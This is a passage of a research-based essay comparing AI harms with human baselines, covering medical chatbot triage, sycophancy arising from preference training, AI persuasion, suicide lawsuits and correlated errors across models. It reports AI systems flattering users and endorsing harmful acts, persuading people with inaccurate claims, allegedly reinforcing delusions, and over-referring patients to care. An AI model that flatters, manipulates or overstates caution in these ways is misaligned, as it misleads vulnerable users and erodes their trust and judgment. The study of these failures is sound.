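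OpenAI reports much better results for GPT-5.5 Instant, which it released in May 2026 and offers to free users of ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of doctors wrote answers to typical health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A second group of doctors compared these answers with the models' in 3,500 reviews. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the doctors' and found that the model's answers missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI also says that the share of health answers flagged for a possible factual error fell by 71 percent in two months, but this figure doesn't show how high the share was to begin with. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the doctors who reviewed the answers may have understood them better than a patient would.

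### What patients do with the answers

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study at Oxford, tested whether good answers from chatbots lead to good decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios to act out. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions that fit it.

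Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before answering. A control group did what they would normally do at home, and most searched the web or relied on what they already knew. Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when working alone |
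|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models did far worse than the models did alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to a little under half of cases.

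Out of every 100 cases, the models identified the problem in about 95 when given the full description and mentioned it in about 69 when a participant described the case, while participants themselves identified it in about 34. The drop from 95 to 69 is partly due to participants leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant added more symptoms later.

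The second drop happened because participants could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39 percent were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

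The usual tests showed none of this. The models mostly passed medical exam questions on the same conditions, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with their help. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, far more often than real people did.

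The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or pay more attention to the reply. The models are also old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and ChatGPT's free users now use newer models, though Llama 3 may still be used in other products because anyone could download it. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant is less likely than older models or doctors to fail to ask for missing information. That would address the first drop directly, but would not necessarily help people choose among the suggestions. Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether better models will produce better decisions, and recommend testing them with real users before release.

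### Would ChatGPT Health send you to hospital?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York were testing it on triage, the decision about how urgently a person needs care. They wrote 60 short case descriptions and varied the patient's race, sex and circumstances to produce 960 prompts (Ramaswamy et al., 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). The main result, which healthcare news sites widely reported, was that ChatGPT Health failed to recommend the emergency room in 52 percent of the cases that needed it.

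The 52 percent figure represents 33 of 64 answers, which covered only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In one version of the asthma case, test results indicated impending respiratory failure, but ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, on the grounds that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

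The researchers also tested four emergencies with unmistakable symptoms (stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta). ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 128 answers. Across all six illnesses, it missed 17 percent of emergencies. Neither 17 nor 52 percent is the rate patients would experience, because that rate depends on how often each kind of emergency occurs.

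Excessive caution was a more common error. When the correct advice was to monitor the problem at home, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor or going to hospital 65 percent of the time. Unnecessary visits cost money and take up appointments, but they are usually less dangerous than a missed emergency.

According to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Medical Economics reports that the company also objected that it had built the product for back-and-forth conversation and had released it to only a limited number of users at the time. The first objection is weak, since people will ask a health chatbot whether they need a doctor even if it isn't intended for diagnosis. The objection about conversation is stronger, because the prompts required the chatbot to answer with a single letter from A to D even if it would normally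 ask questions first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested how much this format mattered (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026). They could not access ChatGPT Health in their region, so they gave the original cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, the models underestimated the urgency in 17 percent of answers on the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, and all of those errors concerned asthma.

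When the models answered the same cases in ordinary prose, the figure rose to 50 percent. But every one of those answers recommended same-day care, which is not an option on the original scale, so the graders had to count it as "within 24 to 48 hours". In a separate test using the researchers' own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to pick a letter.

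Doctors do not always agree on the right answer. In the replication, a physician reviewed 15 disputed answers and chose an urgency level within the original study's accepted range for only six.

The replication suggests that 52 percent is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but it does not show that they catch them reliably. Chatbots had trouble with asthma in both studies, and Ramaswamy and colleagues seem to have found a real weakness with illnesses that are getting worse but do not yet look severe. According to their records, ChatGPT Health was then running on a version of GPT-5 mini, a small model. OpenAI lists better recognition of urgent cases among the improvements in GPT-5.5 Instant.

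### AI that checks a professional's work

The best evidence that AI reduces medical harm comes from systems that work alongside clinicians. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, once used software with fixed decision trees to remind staff about common conditions, but it didn't cover the variety of cases they saw. Its replacement, AI Consult, uses a language model to read the clinician's notes during a visit and warn the clinician if something looks wrong. The clinician then decides whether to change anything.

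*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o, and others did not. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the groups. Fewer errors should eventually mean less harm, but most errors do no lasting damage, so even a study of this size could easily miss the effect on patients. Researchers from Penda and OpenAI ran the study, and OpenAI supplied the model.

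GPT-4o helped clinicians at Penda in Nairobi but not the public in the Oxford study. This is probably because a trained person at Penda had already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts, and could judge whether a warning made sense.

Even doctors miss much of the benefit of using AI. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 American generalists each wrote plans for six of the NOHARM cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans written with AI scored significantly better, but many doctors hardly used it, and they often left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions. Adding all of its recommendations to the doctors' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans they actually wrote or GPT-5.4 alone.

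A large trial in Sweden tested a different kind of AI, image-recognition software for breast X-rays. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every image. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared this with a procedure that used software to decide whether an image needed one reader or two and to help radiologists find suspicious areas. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the group without AI, all of whom joined between April 2021 and December 2022.

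Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, so the share missed fell by about a quarter. The rate of false alarms was the same, and the radiologists had fewer images to read. Detecting more cancers helps only if some of the extra cancers would have caused illness. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a better guide, because it includes those that screening missed. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference is only about 11 cancers and could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that screening with AI is much worse than screening by two radiologists.

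Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the trial used version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara. The trial's results apply to radiologists using that program on one well-defined task, and are not evidence about chatbots.

### How many people ask, and what they would have done instead

OpenAI said in June 2026 that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. That worldwide figure is roughly nine times the number of healthcare visits Americans make, which is about 25 million a week, or 1.3 billion a year. Many of the questions are about diet, insurance or a word in a test report, and carry little risk.

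With this many users, even a very low rate of harm would matter. If bad advice seriously harmed one in 10,000 of them each week, there would be about 1.2 million victims a year, three times the estimate for misdiagnosis in American emergency departments. Nobody has measured the rate, and it may be far lower. Even a low rate of benefit would likewise help many people.

In the United States, Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found in June 2026 that 34 percent of adults use chatbots for health. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15 percent use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. A separate poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that use had risen from 17 percent to 29 percent in two years, according to TechTarget's *Healthcare cost pressures lead patients to use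 AI for health info*.

The harm that chatbots add depends on what their users would otherwise have done. In a survey of adults who had asked AI about their physical health, 58 percent later followed up with a doctor or other provider (KFF, 2026). For them, the chatbot is mainly a source of questions and expectations, and a professional has a chance to correct its mistakes.

The clearest risk is to people who stay away from a doctor because of a chatbot's advice. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 14 percent of recent users had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of AI advice. Gallup estimates that this amounts to 14 million adults. That looks high, because only a quarter of adults surveyed had used AI for health, and 14 percent of a quarter of all adults would be about 9 million.

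Some of those visits were presumably unnecessary. If other chatbots resemble ChatGPT Health, they are more likely to send a healthy person to a doctor than to keep a sick one away. In the Mount Sinai cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health overstated the urgency in 25 percent of answers and understated it in 9 percent. But the harm from a few missed emergencies could outweigh the benefit of avoiding many unnecessary visits. In the Gallup survey, 22 percent of recent users said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 11 percent said it had given them advice they believed was unsafe.

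Others would have searched the web, as most of the control group did in the Oxford study. People who used 2024 chatbots instead of a search engine made no better decisions about what to do and were less likely to identify the problem. That comparison is already out of date, because both chatbots and search engines have changed. KFF notes that many search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so some people who avoid chatbots read AI advice anyway.

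Chatbots have the most to offer people who would otherwise get no advice. In KFF's survey, 19 percent of users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using AI, and 18 percent said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. The second figure was 38 percent among users under 30. Digital Health Insights cites OpenAI data showing that about 70 percent of health conversations take place outside clinic hours.

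The NOHARM results give some reason to think that these people are better off with a chatbot, since doing nothing led to more severe errors than following even the worst model. But doctors had judged those cases worth referring to a specialist and had written the descriptions. People can usually ignore a trivial complaint without harm, but they have to describe a serious one without a doctor's help, and the models in the Oxford study first began to fail at that step. Young adults are the most likely to depend on the chatbot alone. KFF found that 21 percent of Americans under 30 had asked AI about their physical health in the past year and not followed up with a doctor, about twice the share among older adults.

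## Flattery and persuasion in conversation

People also ask chatbots questions that no test could settle, such as whether they treated a friend badly. Someone describing a quarrel has usually taken a side already, and the chatbot gets only that side. It can do harm by agreeing too readily or by talking the person into something false or unwise. There is evidence that AI systems go further than people in both respects in a single conversation, so they may do more harm than people per act here, as well as in total.

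### How training rewards agreement

Sycophancy comes partly from the way developers turn a language model into a chatbot. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) describes the usual method. Human raters compare answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, called the preference model, to score answers. The preference model then scores new answers from the chatbot, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If raters even slightly favour answers that agree with them, the preference model gives such answers higher scores, and training makes the chatbot more likely to agree with its users.

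Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. However, raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

They also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. In each test, a user stated a common misconception, and the preference model scored one reply that agreed and one that corrected the user. It scored the agreeable reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still scored higher 45 percent of the time. The researchers had selected the agreeable replies from thousands of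 attempts for their appeal, so ordinary flattery would probably score lower. They also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its training with the preference model began, so human ratings cannot be the only cause.

Newer research suggests that raters are less to blame. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated agreement with sound claims from agreement with unsound ones. In the collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent. The gap was smaller in two other collections, and often widest where the user was right. But on mistaken claims about morals and relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points. Raters recruited across five countries for another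 collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta found two further sources of flattery. Developers increasingly use language models to grade answers during training. When the grading instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness, a small model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than when they played those values down. Putting a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 already trained models. A chatbot that remembers its users may therefore flatter them more than tests in a blank conversation suggest.

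In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o led ChatGPT to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing the update after three days. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main training signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

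### Chatbots and people judging the same conduct

The main comparison with a human baseline is by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which appeared in *Science* after a 2025 preprint. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, on three sets of messages:

- 3,027 general requests for personal advice, which people had also answered.
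- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In every case, the readers had voted against the person posting.
- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

A language model then classified the replies by whether they explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On the general requests, people endorsed the user's actions 39 percent of the time, and the models averaged 48 percentage points higher. The models sided with 51 percent of the Reddit posters whom readers had condemned, and endorsed 47 percent of the harmful acts.

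News reports usually say that the models endorsed users "49% more often" than people did. Stanford University (2026) applies that figure to the advice requests and Reddit posts together. Because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero, the figure only makes sense as a gap of 49 percentage points, which is much larger than a 49% relative increase.

Other features of the study make the models look worse than they are. The percentages leave out replies with no clear verdict. A typical model gave a verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it explicitly endorsed about 10 percent of the full set. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers chose posts that the crowd had condemned, although some individual readers presumably took the poster's side. The human advice also came from newspaper columnists and popular Reddit replies. Strangers can easily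 be blunt, but many people would otherwise have asked a friend, who might well have taken their side. A fairer baseline would narrow the 48-point gap, but would close it only if friends were very indulgent.

Cheng and colleagues then measured how flattery affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by half a point. The effects were about one and a half to three times as large when participants read a single reply about an imagined quarrel. In letters to the other person, 75 percent of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared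 with 50 percent after a flattering one.

The study had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. It also measured intentions just after the conversation, so it is unknown whether anyone lost a friend.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all the replies. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but flattery influenced them just as much when they thought it came from an AI. A flattering reply from a chatbot therefore seems to do about as much damage as the same reply from a person. In the formula for total harm, flattery raises the probability of harm per conversation rather than its severity.

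Flattery may also lead people to have more conversations with AI systems. Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to come back. A developer that reduces flattery may lose users to one that doesn't.

### AI against human persuaders

Flattery mostly confirms what people already think, but researchers have also tested whether AI can change people's minds better than other people can. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*), 820 participants debated either a person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81.7 percent higher than in debates between people. If a human debater succeeded 30 percent of the time, GPT-4 would succeed about 44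 percent of the time. Without the personal information, its advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The human debaters may not have tried very hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people were offered money to persuade quiz takers to choose a particular answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still more persuasive than they were, whether the answer was right or wrong. In other comparisons, humans were more persuasive, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context, such as the topic.

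In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a model persuasive, using 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models mattered less, which makes personal data look less important than it did in the GPT-4 debates. The most effective methods worked by putting more information into the conversation. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate.

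*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test of AI persuasion so far. Participants in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

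| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two studies was more persuasive than the AI was in its average conversation.

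The AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all groups, the number of claims closely tracked how far opinions moved.

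False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up. Listeners therefore have little protection against an inaccurate persuader, whether human or AI, and an AI can make far more claims in the same time.

### When a changed opinion does harm

None of these experiments shows that AI persuasion harmed anybody. Changing someone's view of a government policy does harm only if the new view is worse or leads to a harmful act. Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour in only one experiment, in which they gave participants £1 and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. A fraudster could use the same ability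 to get money for himself.

Most of the effect also wears off. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that long. The remaining 1.9 points might still matter in a close election, but they measure agreement with a policy rather than vote share.

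Persuasive AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so the outcome depends on what the operator tells the system to argue for.

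How much harm AI persuasion adds depends on what it replaces. Much human political advocacy is already selective or misleading. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A campaign that replaced its canvassers with an accurate model might leave voters better informed. The danger is greater where the need for human labour used to limit persuasion, because someone with a false message no longer has to recruit thousands of people willing to repeat it.

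### Suicides and delusions

The most serious allegations concern people who were already vulnerable. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their son towards suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

Many similar cases have followed. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated lawsuits. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes one in which a father says that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced his 15-year-old son that a person of his character was bound to suffer. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder claims the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to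 attempt suicide. In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI over a range of alleged offences, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

These are allegations, and causation will be hard to establish. Someone may confide in a chatbot because a crisis has already begun. The transcripts can show that a chatbot agreed with a delusion or failed to urge someone to get help, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot. Sycophancy is still a plausible cause, because agreement is especially dangerous when a person is delusional or in despair. A friend in the same conversation might become alarmed and call someone.

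The number of lawsuits also gives no rate of harm. The closest thing to a denominator comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A further estimate of 0.15 percent, which partly overlaps with the others, was for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* multiplies the first two shares by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time:

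0.15% × 800 million = 1.2 million people

0.07% × 800 million = 560,000 people

These are estimates of how many people in distress use ChatGPT, whatever caused the distress. Any service with 800 million users, including a telephone network, will have many who are suicidal or psychotic. To estimate added harm, researchers would need to know how many of these people got worse because of the chatbot and how many got better because of it. The 1.2 million figure would be the same even if the chatbot helped twice as many of them as it harmed, for a net benefit.

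The figures are rough even as a count of people in distress. OpenAI says its detection system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. A system that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce 800,000 false alarms a week. It would also miss people who hide their intentions.

How ChatGPT responds to these users matters more than how many there are. OpenAI asked clinicians to compare its updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. They found that the updated model gave 52 percent fewer unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm, and 39 percent fewer about psychosis and other severe symptoms. In a separate automated test on suicide and self-harm, the updated model met OpenAI's standards 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI chose test conversations in which it expected failures, so the remaining 9 percent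 is not an estimate of the failure rate for the 1.2 million users. The standards are also debatable, since clinicians judging the same answer agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

A chatbot built for therapy can help people with mental illness. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, or were at risk of one. Over four weeks, symptoms improved more in people who used Therabot than in people on a waiting list. The trial is good evidence that a specialised chatbot is better than no treatment, which is the alternative for many people. However, it did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, and staff monitored the conversations, a safeguard that users of general-purpose chatbots cannot count on.

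### Do newer models flatter less?

OpenAI's tests suggest that developers can reduce the most dangerous kinds of agreement. In difficult conversations with users who seemed emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, clinicians found 42 percent fewer unsatisfactory answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But OpenAI evaluated its own product against its own standards. A chatbot that responds well to a suicidal user may also still tell someone who is not in crisis that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault.

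The comparison by Cheng and colleagues covers that ordinary kind of flattery, but it used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and newer ones may disagree with users more often. The problem may persist, though, because in the Meta experiments user profiles increased inappropriate agreement on average across 14 models. To compare current chatbots with people, researchers would need to repeat the test with the chatbot's memory of each user switched on, and use the advice of friends as the human baseline.

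## Shared errors: when every copy makes the same mistake

A chatbot that wrongly takes one user's side in a quarrel is probably doing the same for thousands of others, because they are all talking to copies of one model. Bad advice from friends varies more, since each friend has different habits and blind spots. Even if chatbots and friends make the same number of mistakes on average, the chatbots' mistakes cluster more, so they can do more harm on their worst day.

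### The same average, a different worst day

Suppose that n decision-makers each make one decision a day and get it wrong with probability p. They could be 10,000 drivers or 10,000 copies of a driving program. The average number of errors is n × p in either case. The variance, which measures how far the daily number strays from that average, also depends on r, the correlation between the errors of any two decision-makers:

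variance = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) r]

If r is 0, one decision-maker's error makes another's no more likely, and if r is 1, either all of them err or none do. Each decision-maker contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes r times that amount. A large workforce has so many pairs that even a weak correlation greatly increases the variance.

The table uses 10,000 decision-makers and an error rate of 1 percent. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

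| Correlation (r) | Average errors per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

With no correlation, the decision-makers make between 70 and 130 errors in total on nearly every day. With perfect correlation, they make none on 99 days in 100 and 10,000 on the other. For values in between, the formula gives the spread of daily errors but not the exact pattern. For example, the correlation would be 0.1 if the decision-makers acted independently on nine days out of ten and as a single unit on the tenth. All 10,000 would then fail together on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years. An inspector who watched them for a year would probably not see this happen.

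Adding more independent workers makes the total more predictable relative to its size, but adding more copies hardly helps. With a million independent workers, the standard deviation is 1 percent of the average. With a correlation of 0.1 between copies, it stays at about three times the average however many copies are added.

An AI system can also be much safer than people on average but do more harm on its worst days. Suppose people make errors 1 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.01 between any two people's errors, and copies of an AI system make errors 0.2 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.5. Among 10,000 decision-makers, the AI copies would make a fifth as many errors on average, but the standard deviation of their total errors would be about 316, compared with 100 for people.

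If each error does the same damage however many others occur, the long-run harm depends only on the average number of errors. Clustering matters when errors make one another worse. A city that can tow 200 cars a day can handle 100 breakdowns every day, but 10,000 at once would block ambulances. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies similar reasoning to finance, where many AI agents running on one model could together cause larger losses than an institution can tolerate, even if each agent looks acceptable by itself.

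Clustering also matters when several decision-makers judge the same person. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies that each wrongly reject two out of ten excellent candidates. Each company's error rate is 20 percent whether or not they reject the same people. But if all three reject the same two, those two are rejected everywhere, whereas if no candidate is rejected twice, everyone is still accepted by at least two companies.

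### Do rival AI systems make the same mistakes?

Copies of one model do not always make the same mistakes. In the Oxford study of medical chatbots, two people described the same brain bleed in very similar words and got opposite advice. But models from competing companies share more errors than one would expect given their separate origins.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, whereas random choice among three wrong answers would give 33 percent. For 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that continues, models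 will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but a larger share of those mistakes will be the same across models.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Kim and colleagues did not give the same questions to people, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) offers a rough human comparison from forecasting. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, for the probability of 568 events with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters.

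Averaging three forecasts removes about half of the error variance at a correlation of 0.2, but only about 15 percent at 0.77. The true gap between models and people may be smaller, because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions. An event that surprises everybody also pushes human and model forecasts wrong in the same direction.

Commercial products show the same pattern. Toups and colleagues found that speech-recognition systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google misidentified 22, 26 and 47 percent of the recordings in one collection of spoken digits. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed together on fewer than 3 percent of the recordings, but they did so on 13 percent. Across the speech, text and image systems in the study, when one product improved, only about a tenth of the improvement was on cases that both of its rivals got wrong.

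Shared errors weaken some common safeguards. Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, but Kim and colleagues found that the grader overrates weaker models because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most application developers keep a backup model from a second provider. The backup protects them if the first provider's service breaks down, but it helps less if both models make the same mistake.

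Human reviewers can catch these mistakes if people tend to make different ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports that they do. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and easily counted objects and read text in images, which gave models more trouble. The contrast may be exaggerated, because the researchers wrote the questions to make models fail. On everyday reasoning, however, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that 46 models made remarkably consistent errors and that people tended to make similar ones, so a human reviewer would be much less useful there.

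### Rejected by every employer

In hiring, shared errors could shut the same person out of job after job. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether this becomes more likely when AI systems share components. They trained models to predict, for example, whether a person had a job or health insurance. In some sets, the models all learned from the same people's records, while in others each learned from a separate sample of the same population. The models with shared training data generally failed the same individuals more often. Checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed this, because the error rates were nearly identical. Building on a shared base model had mixed effects, and in the image experiments it made the failures less concentrated than training from scratch.

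*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) studied more than 4 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games and recommends those whose play resembles that of current employees. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, as did 4 percent of those who applied for ten. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8 percent, the figures would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent.

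For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. This is weaker evidence against algorithms than it seems, because the economists had designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about them. Real applicants differ in ability, and human recruiters working separately would also tend to turn down the weakest. Pymetrics also did not shut anyone out completely when the researchers had 939 applicants assessed by up to 495 models. Even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations.

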